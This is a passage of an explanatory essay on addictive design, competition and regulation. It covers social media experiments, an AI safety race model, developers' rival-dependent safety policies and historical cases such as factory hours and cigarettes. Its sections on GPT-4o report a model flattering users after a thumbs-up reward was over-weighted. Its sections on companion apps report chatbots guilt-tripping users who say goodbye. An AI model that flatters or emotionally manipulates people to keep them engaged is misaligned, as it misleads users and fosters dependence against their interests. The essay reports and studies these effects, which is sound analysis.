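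If the content is worth only 1, the same formulas imply that a rival makes the free platform more addictive. Without a rival, the platform chooses an addictiveness level of 1.25, which is mild enough to keep users who dislike addictive features. Once the rival takes many of those users, the platform has less reason to hold back and raises the level to 1.5. In this example, the rival makes the free platform less addictive only if the content is worth more than 1.2.

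The calm rival also does worse if people want to be where their friends are, because the free platform has more users. Hemant Bhargava therefore proposes an engagement tax. Every platform would pay tax on the hours people spent on it, and the government would return the money to users as vouchers usable only for subscriptions. If each user spent an hour a day on a free platform and the tax were 10 cents an hour, each would get a voucher worth about $3 a month, enough to cover about half of a $6 subscription. Officials would not have to decide which content or features were harmful.

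The tax and the voucher could have opposite effects on addictiveness. In the example with a fifth of users, a voucher worth a sixth of the rival's original price would cut the free platform's share from 60 to 57 percent, but the platform's addictiveness would rise slightly, from 1.5 to 1.54, because the people who left would again be those who disliked the features. The tax should reduce addictiveness because it makes each extra hour less profitable. Hemant Bhargava expects a gentler market overall, but he argues this from intuition and does not calculate the combined effect.

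A rival that becomes more addictive can lead a platform to do the same while the platform appears to improve. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who opens Instagram on 60 percent of days if she is moderately interested and on 90 percent if she is addicted. Instagram earns 1 on each day she uses it, and can get her addicted by giving up 6 at the start, for example by showing fewer ads. If income loses 5 percent of its value with each day's delay, leaving her moderately interested is worth 12.4 to Instagram and getting her addicted is worth 12.1 after subtracting the 6, so Instagram leaves her as she is.

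Instagram's competitors then become more addictive. If the user skips Instagram for a day, she is now only half as likely to open it the next day. Getting her addicted is worth 10.7 to Instagram, compared with 9.4 for leaving her moderately interested, so Instagram makes the sacrifice needed to get her addicted. It earns less than before, and she now opens it on more than 80 percent of days.

The usual measure treats ads as the price of a free app, so Instagram counts as better value in this example because it shows fewer ads, even though it has become more addictive. The FTC similarly used a growing number of ads as evidence that Meta's apps had got worse. The example depends on close numbers and fixes the competitors' behaviour in advance. Calvano and colleagues leave open when the effect would occur if several apps kept responding to each other. They also use nearly the same mathematics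 for an app that makes its users more satisfied, so their model can't be used to determine whether someone who returns more often is satisfied or addicted.

### A race to build AI first

Competing apps can each get some of a user's time, but the first company to build a very powerful AI might take almost everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

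If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0, so when *e* is 1, each team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When *μ* and *e* are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, one of two teams can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by lowering its safety by one point. A win has value only if no disaster follows, which has probability *s*, so the gain is worth *s* points. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now one point more likely in those cases, so it loses half a point on average. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.5. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose by cutting safety, and they all cut it to 0.2.

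The chance of a disaster also depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, which averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

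Less hostile teams take fewer risks. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering *e* to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero with two teams and from 80 to 60 percent with five. More teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

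These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, one decision about safety and no government that could punish a careless team. The pressure would be weaker if several companies could share the market or learn from small accidents. The direction of the effects, particularly the link between a leader's caution and its lead, is more useful than their size.

In the model, the danger comes from teams comparing their capabilities. That is some reason to worry when AI companies publish how capable their latest systems are, but it is no reason to hide safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy could prevent the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

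### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have put similar reasoning into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

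According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic originally promised to stop training a model that reached certain dangerous abilities unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

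The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, warns that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

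An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

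The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation in which the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but that leaves the decision to the company. The promise to match careful competitors could help preserve high standards once every company had them, but it would not make any company adopt them first.

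These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but weaker evidence that it has already made AI models more dangerous. The policy says that the feared situation, in which one company pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped the promise to pause without lowering any of its existing protections.

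Competition may not have been the only reason for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. A company that wants to escape a promise also has an incentive to blame its rivals. But this justification predates 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

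Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 shows that a developer can slow down while others continue. The delay fits the race model, in which a leader has room for some caution, but it could also reflect the values of the people in charge. A similar delay by a company in second or third place would be better evidence that developers can stay cautious under competition.

### What happened in real markets

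Very few studies have examined how a new rival, a merger or a competitor's exit changed a product's addictiveness. Ichihashi and Kim call for research on which features are addictive by their definition and how those features affect the time users spend. The papers presenting their model and the other three described here do not test the models' predictions on data from real markets.

TikTok's arrival is the best-known case. Meta responded with Reels, which fits the prediction that platforms become more absorbing when they compete for the same users' time. But no comparison group shows what Meta would have done without TikTok.

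Hemant Bhargava cites a study by Borwankar and colleagues, who found that Twitter earned less from advertising after it let users help monitor posts, because people used the site less and posted less. This supports the claim that a gentler design can reduce a company's revenue, but it does not show whether users spent the lost time on rival sites, which would put competitive pressure on Twitter to change back.

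A better study would follow several apps as a rival entered or left some countries but not others, as when India banned TikTok in 2020. Researchers would record each remaining app's autoplay settings, stopping points, ads and notifications before and after the ban, in India and in countries that kept TikTok. If an app went from 10 notifications a day to 12 in India and 15 elsewhere, and the countries were otherwise similar, TikTok's presence would explain 3 of the 5 notifications added elsewhere.

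The researchers would also need to track people's total screen time and sleep, to see whether the features took time from other apps or from the rest of life. To learn whether people wanted the features, the researchers could have the companies switch the features off for a month for randomly chosen users. Before the next month began, all the users would choose which version to have for that month. Meta has already run part of such an experiment by withholding Reels from some users, so a regulator with the power to demand company data could get some of the evidence quickly.

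Researchers could compare how long frontier AI developers tested each model, and which planned tests they dropped, with and without a rival about to release a similar model. The answer would be less certain because there are few frontier developers and they choose their release dates partly in response to each other. Researchers would also need a record of the original test plans made before the pressure began, which the outside evaluators in Amodei's proposal could keep.

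## How much harm comes from the design itself?

The case for restricting addictive design combines three claims: people use these products more than they want, the use harms them, and particular features cause the harm. Each claim can be true without the next. A person may watch more videos than she meant to without being harmed. An app may also make her miserable because of what her classmates post there, even if its endless feed does her no harm.

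### Do people use social media more than they want?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the best-known test of the first claim. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned some participants a bonus for cutting down and, separately, gave a random subset a tool for limiting their own time.

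The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps today therefore makes people use them more later. That alone doesn't show a problem, since people also form habits they are glad to have.

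The limits are better evidence of a problem. People could set a daily maximum for each app, starting the next day, and most could not immediately override it. Without being paid to, 78 percent kept limits low enough to restrict their use until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. People also gave up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone who could stop at will would have little reason to do.

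Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured 22 minutes because overuse strengthens the habit. In a simplified version, each minute of overuse leads to slightly more than half a minute of extra use later, which leads to further use at the same rate, so 22 minutes eventually grow to about 48. The larger figure therefore depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

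The volunteers were not typical Americans, and the experiment began early in the pandemic. The surveys also walked people through setting their limits, so an off switch buried in a menu would probably achieve less. In a later summary, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that their participants were 34 on average and that short videos have since become much more popular. The experiment included nobody under 18, but about 40 percent of teenagers say they wish they spent less time on devices and social media, according to surveys cited in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

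The effect varied widely around the average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece against that year's verdicts, quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who would reserve the word "addiction" for the few people who cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives. Her view is compatible with the experiment, because economists use "addiction" for any combination of habit and poor self-control, including mild cases.

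Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is about $80 a year, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so people can overuse an app and still prefer having it. The 31 percent figure is not the share of use that design causes, because people can find something hard to resist even if nobody designed it that way. Many participants also said they ate too much unhealthy food and exercised too little.

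### Quitting alone and quitting together

Estimates of an app's value usually measure what a person would lose by leaving while everyone else stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students what they would want if everyone left.

The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later draw a random offer for some students and carry it out if it met the student's price, so students had no reason to exaggerate. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. If the other participants at their university were also being paid to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37, because an app is less useful with fewer people on it.

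Finally, students said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate, themselves included. TikTok users would pay $24 on average to make this happen, and Instagram users $6. Together with the first answers, these figures imply the following averages for current users:

| Compared with nobody on campus using the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
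|---|---|---|
| The student and everyone else use it | $24 worse | $6 worse |
| Everyone else uses it and the student does not | $79 worse | $53 worse |

A TikTok user who would prefer that the app didn't exist would still have to be paid $55 to quit. She is $24 worse off than she would be without TikTok in the world, but if she quit alone she would be $79 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can affect even people with perfect self-control, so a timer would not solve their problem. Among users who would rather the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Students did not want to get rid of navigation apps in the same way, so the result doesn't simply reflect how the researchers asked the question.

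The gap matters to regulation because a rule can appear harmful by one measure and beneficial by the other. Suppose a rule took TikTok away from everyone on a campus for four weeks. A regulator would count a loss of $55 per user by the first measure and a gain of $24 by the second. The trap is another reason to doubt Judge Boasberg's view that heavy use shows that customers are satisfied.

A personal off switch does little for someone who fears being left out, but a shared arrangement can do more. Allcott and colleagues describe a pledge by American parents to keep smartphones from their children until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed.

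The trap also lets companies win users without improving their product, by making it more unpleasant to stay away. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. They want regulators to examine features like these. They doubt that breaking up large platforms would necessarily help, because people can also feel left out of several small networks.

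The study does not justify a ban. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid something for a campus-wide deactivation, so many others would have been worse off. When the researchers asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Students also thought the Instagram deactivation had only about a 45 percent chance of going ahead, although those who thought it more likely valued the app even less. Some members of the research team have founded a company that organises group breaks from social media, which gives them an interest in the idea.

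### Does the use harm people?

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on social media and mood, which took place before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

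People who left Facebook for the full six weeks reported an improvement in emotional state of 0.060 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram reported 0.041. A gain of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the group to just ahead of 52 percent of it. A review that the researchers cite found that psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

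Data from people's phones help explain why the effects were small. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore shows how using Instagram compares with using other apps, but provides little evidence about how it compares with sleep or time with friends.

U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood, mental health* describes another trial, in which 467 adults blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. They slept about 18 minutes more each night, exercised more and spent more time with other people, and their mood and mental health clearly improved. But the block covered far more than social media. People in such trials also know what they have given up, so their hopes may influence their answers. The election study reduced this problem by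 having its control group quit for a week too.

Meta's researchers took part in the election study, though the academics were unpaid and Meta could not block the results. Other experiments have found similarly modest effects. A four-week break from Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The bonus in *Digital Addiction* improved it by the same amount, mostly through better concentration.

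### The dispute over teenagers

American teenagers' mental health has worsened since about 2012. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge think smartphones and social media are a major cause. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that the measured effects are too small to explain the decline. One index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, nine times what people gained by leaving Instagram. If the gain from quitting is roughly equal to the harm from use, something else must explain most of the decline.

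In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), the sociologist Chris Felton thinks this argument uses the wrong experiments. A typical trial has one person quit social media for a few weeks after years of use while her friends carry on, but Haidt's claim is about a whole generation joining at an impressionable age and staying for years. Someone who quits may still compare herself with others in the way she learned online. She may also miss out on plans her friends make there, or be affected by their low moods.

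Suppose mass adoption made teenagers 0.30 standard deviations unhappier, with 0.04 coming from each teenager's own current use and 0.26 from everyone else's use and from lasting habits. A trial in which individuals quit would detect only the 0.04. These invented figures show only that small experimental effects are compatible with a large social one. Felton takes the same view, but does not endorse Haidt's explanation outright and accepts that economic conditions may also have harmed teenagers. Haidt and his research group commented on the paper.

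Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, to different conditions. Facebook's spread through US colleges in 2004 and 2005 came close to such a trial, because whole student bodies gained access at different times. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. This supports the second claim but fits poorly with the third, because Facebook did not yet have a news feed. Students may have suffered from comparing themselves with one another, which a ban on autoplay or endless scrolling would not prevent.

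The experiments therefore support a small average harm to adults. A larger harm to teenagers is plausible, but nobody has established its size.

### Do particular features cause the harm?

Researchers have a good record of which features companies use. Chen and colleagues posed as European teenagers on 17 very large platforms and catalogued 63 designs that prolong use, in 583 instances. They sorted the designs by strategy:

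- **Pressure** creates social or other obligations to come back.
- **Enticement** appeals to pleasure, curiosity or the hope of a reward.
- **Trapping** makes it harder to leave.
- **Lulling** removes effort and decisions, so that people continue without thinking.

Social media platforms used twice as many of these designs as the other platforms. Regulators can use the catalogue to decide where to look, but a platform with 40 such features is not necessarily more harmful than one with 20.

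Autoplay is the feature with the clearest experimental evidence. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, people who had been watching about 50 minutes a day watched 21 minutes less when they turned it off. Before the trial, 95 percent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84 percent thought they watched a reasonable amount. A feature can therefore add a lot of viewing without making people feel they have lost control. The trial did not test whether the extra viewing reduced anyone's sleep or made them unhappy.

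Recommendations can have a similar effect. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experimental video site where researchers changed only the rule for choosing what to suggest beside each video. When the rule favoured similar videos, people watched for longer in each session. This result, too, is evidence of an effect on viewing time but doesn't establish harm.

Outside researchers cannot remove endless scrolling from TikTok, so they try to interrupt it. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) had 104 people try three interruptions on short-video apps over seven days. One was a pop-up, and the others used visual effects or vibration that grew stronger for up to three and a half minutes. Such trials can find an interruption that works well, but they don't show how people would behave if the feed had an end.

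The benefit of limiting notifications depends on how they are limited. In a one-week trial with 205 people, switching notifications off did not change how often people checked their phones or how long they used them. In a trial with 237 people, reported by Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, those who received their notifications in a few batches a day felt better, while those who received none gained little and worried more about missing out. A rule that turned all notifications off might therefore do less good than one that grouped them.

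Some researchers look for addiction in viewing records instead. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted this equation to more than a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers, and to a second, smaller group of users:

*p* = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCT*

Here *p* is the user's estimated preference for a video, *C* is a measure of how long she watches it, and *T* is how much she has already watched in that session. If *w* is positive, earlier viewing makes the next video more attractive, which the researchers interpret as addiction. They found a positive *w* for short videos but almost no such pattern on a shopping site.

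The pattern has other explanations. A viewer with a free evening would watch more throughout the session, and an app that learned her tastes would show her better videos as it went on. The estimate of *p* also depends partly on how much of the video she watched, so viewing time appears on both sides of the equation.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A chatbot can also have features that keep people coming back, such as praise. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, including foolish plans and decisions to stop taking medication. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

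OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of those that score well. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

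Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and a flattering one gets 6, while users rate the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes the model more flattering. A company can cause this without intending to, by giving enough weight to ratings that rise when users are flattered.

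Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A trial that measures what users like will tend to favor flattery for the same reason the ratings did.

This episode is unusually good evidence that a design choice changed a product's behaviour, because OpenAI made the change, saw the result and reversed it. It is weaker evidence of harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) tested for harm directly. It found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became surer they were right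 and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that removed the flattery could lose users to one that kept it.

### Companions and dependence

Some people become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users a week, that would be about 1.2 million people.

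Fang and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. The researchers assigned the type of voice and conversation at random, and these had smaller and more mixed effects.

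Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can also reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to such a chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person. People who feel better for an evening may still become dependent over a year, as they can with alcohol.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues in the same research group, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about four in ten, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In controlled experiments, these replies led to up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, which makes this a clearer case of addictive design than autoplay.

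Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users in randomized trials with 3,532 participants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that, over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but wanted their company more. A month of regular use did not measurably improve psychological or social health. One would expect this pattern from an addictive feature, though a month is too short to tell whether lasting harm follows.

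### Separating a feature from a user's circumstances

Suppose heavy users of a companion app score 10 points higher on a loneliness scale than light users. The company randomly gives half its users a version that displays pleas to stay when they try to leave, and the other half a version that displays a simple goodbye. If the first group scores 2 points higher after six months, the pleas caused those 2 points, however lonely users were at the start. The 10-point gap can't show how much loneliness the design causes, because lonely people may use the app more.

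A feature and a user's circumstances can also cause harm together. An average effect of 2 points might mean 20 points for one user in ten and nothing for the rest. To find out who was at risk, researchers would need to record people's loneliness, sleep and health before the trial. If the company could identify the group being harmed, it could switch the feature off only for that group.

Researchers running such a trial would have to measure harm as well as time and, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, find out whether people would choose the feature in advance. For features that work through friends, such as visible like counts, they would need to change the app for whole schools, because a teenager whose own counts are hidden can still feel pressure from everyone else's.

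The main obstacle is the number of people a trial needs. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. The Netflix trial had 38 per group, enough to detect an effect on mood of about 0.64, which is more than ten times the effect of leaving Facebook. If one feature accounted for a quarter of Instagram's measured effect, or about 0.01, researchers would need roughly 160,000 people in each group, and more if they assigned whole schools to each group. Only the platforms can easily run trials that large, and a regulator could require the platforms to include questions about sleep and mood.

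## How earlier industries were brought under rules, and how long it took

Governments relied on doctors' reports, crash records and atmospheric chemistry, not trials with 160,000 people in each group, when they regulated factory hours, car safety, cigarettes, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They still took 12 to 49 years to get from the first good evidence of harm to the first binding rule.

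| Case | First good evidence | First binding rule | Years between | When most of the change had come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory hours | 1784, doctors' report on a cotton mill | 1833, Factory Act with inspectors | 49 | 1850, fixed working day |
| US car safety | 1954, Cornell crash study | 1966, federal safety Act | 12 | 1983, deaths per mile half the 1966 rate |
| US cigarettes | 1950, studies of lung cancer patients | 1965, law on warning labels | 15 | 2004, smoking rate half the 1965 rate |
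| US leaded petrol | 1924, deaths of refinery workers | 1973, limits on lead in petrol | 49 | 1991, lead in blood down by over three-quarters |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, paper in *Nature* | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | 1996, production almost over in rich countries |

Choosing these dates takes some judgement. Parliament had passed several earlier factory laws, for example, but none created paid inspectors, and mill owners largely ignored them. The ozone treaty took at least as long to follow the evidence as the car safety law did, but it worked quickly once it was in place. Rich countries almost stopped making the main chemicals within nine years, while the cigarette labels did little to reduce smoking.

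### Factory hours

A British mill owner who shortened the working day in 1800 left expensive machines idle while his rivals' machines ran. The physician Thomas Percival and other Manchester doctors had already investigated a fever at a cotton mill in 1784 and recommended shorter hours for children. By the 1830s, even some mill owners were calling for better conditions. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* also credits the battle for political reform and the anti-slavery campaign, since campaigners compared the treatment of mill children to slavery.

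Britain's 1833 Factory Act kept children under nine out of most textile mills. Once fully in force, it limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week and those aged 13 to 17 to 69. Four inspectors covered about 4,000 mills, and evasion was common. An inspector who visited four mills a day would have needed 250 working days to see each of his mills once. Inspectors also could not easily check a child's age, because England began registering births only in 1837, so they relied on a surgeon's certificate that the child looked old enough.

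Enforcement improved as the inspectors became less deferential to leading employers. In *Leonard Horner*, Martin describes the career of the most influential inspector, who worked mainly in Lancashire for 26 years, and judges the experiment a success. The Act did not ruin the economy, although its opponents had predicted that it would.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to 10 hours of work a day. Some owners then worked people in relays with staggered breaks, so that inspectors could not tell how long each person had worked. In 1850 Parliament raised the limit to 10.5 hours but required them to fall within a fixed 12-hour period. The new limit was looser, but inspectors could enforce it by checking whether anyone was still working after closing time.

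Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argues that large mill owners gained from the 1833 Act. Steam-powered mills could run steadily all year, but mills that relied on a river had to stop when the water was low and make up the time later with very long days, so a limit on hours hurt them more. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) likens this to what the economist Bruce Yandle called an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some people support a rule on moral grounds and others because they profit from it. It finds Marvel's claim credible but not proven. The claim explains the support of some large owners for the 1833 Act better than it explains the Ten Hours Act, which many owners of steam-powered mills fought.

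### Did safety sell?

US carmakers of the 1950s competed on style and horsepower, and many executives feared that any mention of crashes would put customers off. In December 1954, researchers at Cornell University published a study of crash reports from police and doctors. They found that being thrown from the car more than doubled a person's risk of significant injury, although many drivers believed it would save them.

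Ford responded with its 1956 models, which came with stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel as standard, and seat belts as an option. It set aside a third of its advertising budget to promote safety. When Chevrolet, a GM brand, pulled ahead in sales that winter, Ford dropped the safety theme. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad*.

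Ronan (1979) disputes that conclusion in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US transport department. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. About one Ford buyer in seven ordered belts, whereas only one buyer in 25 had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers who had been making about 50 a month. GM had said it would not offer belts, but began to do so after Ford did.

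Six in seven buyers still went without seat belts. Ronan calculates that fitting belts to every car would have cost Ford over $37.5 million a year, mostly for customers who had not asked for them. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that many customers thought belts unsafe and uncomfortable, and removed them "in droves". Demand was high enough to support belts as an optional extra, but too low to make them standard without a law.

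Ronan also blames Ford's retreat for 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years, using Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle could save 20,000 people a year. That assumes people would have worn them. In the early 1980s, before states required it, only about 14 percent of Americans in cars wore seat belts. At that rate, the ten-year figure would be about 28,000.

Congress acted after the activist Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and the public learned that GM had hired private detectives to investigate him. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set standards for all new cars. Carmakers soon had to install seat belts whether or not buyers asked for them, so no company lost money to its rivals by installing them.

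The US road death rate fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.26 in 2023, but it had already fallen from about 24 in 1921. The average decline was 3.3 percent a year before the Act and 2.6 percent a year after it. Better roads and medicine contributed throughout, so the long trend does not show how many lives the Act saved, and Peltzman doubted that the early rules saved any. The evidence for seat belts is stronger. Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones that did not, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts.

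### Cigarettes and the tar machine

In 1950, British and American researchers found that lung cancer patients were far more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Cigarette companies began competing to reassure smokers with filters and low-tar claims. According to the FTC staff paper *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, the FTC banned advertisements about tar and nicotine in 1960 and reversed its policy in 1966, so for six years a company that made a lower-tar cigarette could not advertise that it was lower in tar.

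Once the claims returned, low-tar brands, with 15 milligrams or less, grew from 2 percent of US sales in 1967 to 56 percent in 1981. But a machine measured the tar by smoking every cigarette the same way. Companies put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and lowered the reading. Smokers who wanted their usual nicotine covered the holes with their fingers, inhaled more deeply or smoked more. The US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that low-tar designs had not meaningfully benefited public health. The companies had competed for better readings without making the product safer, as Kaplan fears AI developers would if regulators measured capability by perplexity.

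The Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required warning labels the next year. Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, found that the labels had no significant effect on smoking and helped protect tobacco companies from lawsuits. In 1998 the largest companies settled claims by 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and agreed to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. They immediately raised prices by 45 cents a packet, so smokers paid for much of the settlement.

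About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 percent did in 2022. Annual sales fell from a peak of about 637 billion cigarettes in 1981 to 203 billion in 2019, according to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2019*. Sales had already fallen to 484 billion by 1996, before the settlement, so the settlement explains only part of the decline. Taxes and indoor smoking bans also contributed.

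### What the 1971 advertising ban did for the companies

Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from 2 January 1971. To see why companies might welcome such a ban, suppose two of them would each earn 100 without advertising. A campaign costs 20 and takes 30 in profit from the other company, but creates no new smokers.

| | B does not advertise | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
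| A does not advertise | 100, 100 | 70, 110 |
| A advertises | 110, 70 | 80, 80 |

As in the autoplay game, each company would earn less if it alone stopped advertising, so both advertise and earn 80. Under a ban, each earns 100, and they don't need an agreement that might break antitrust law.

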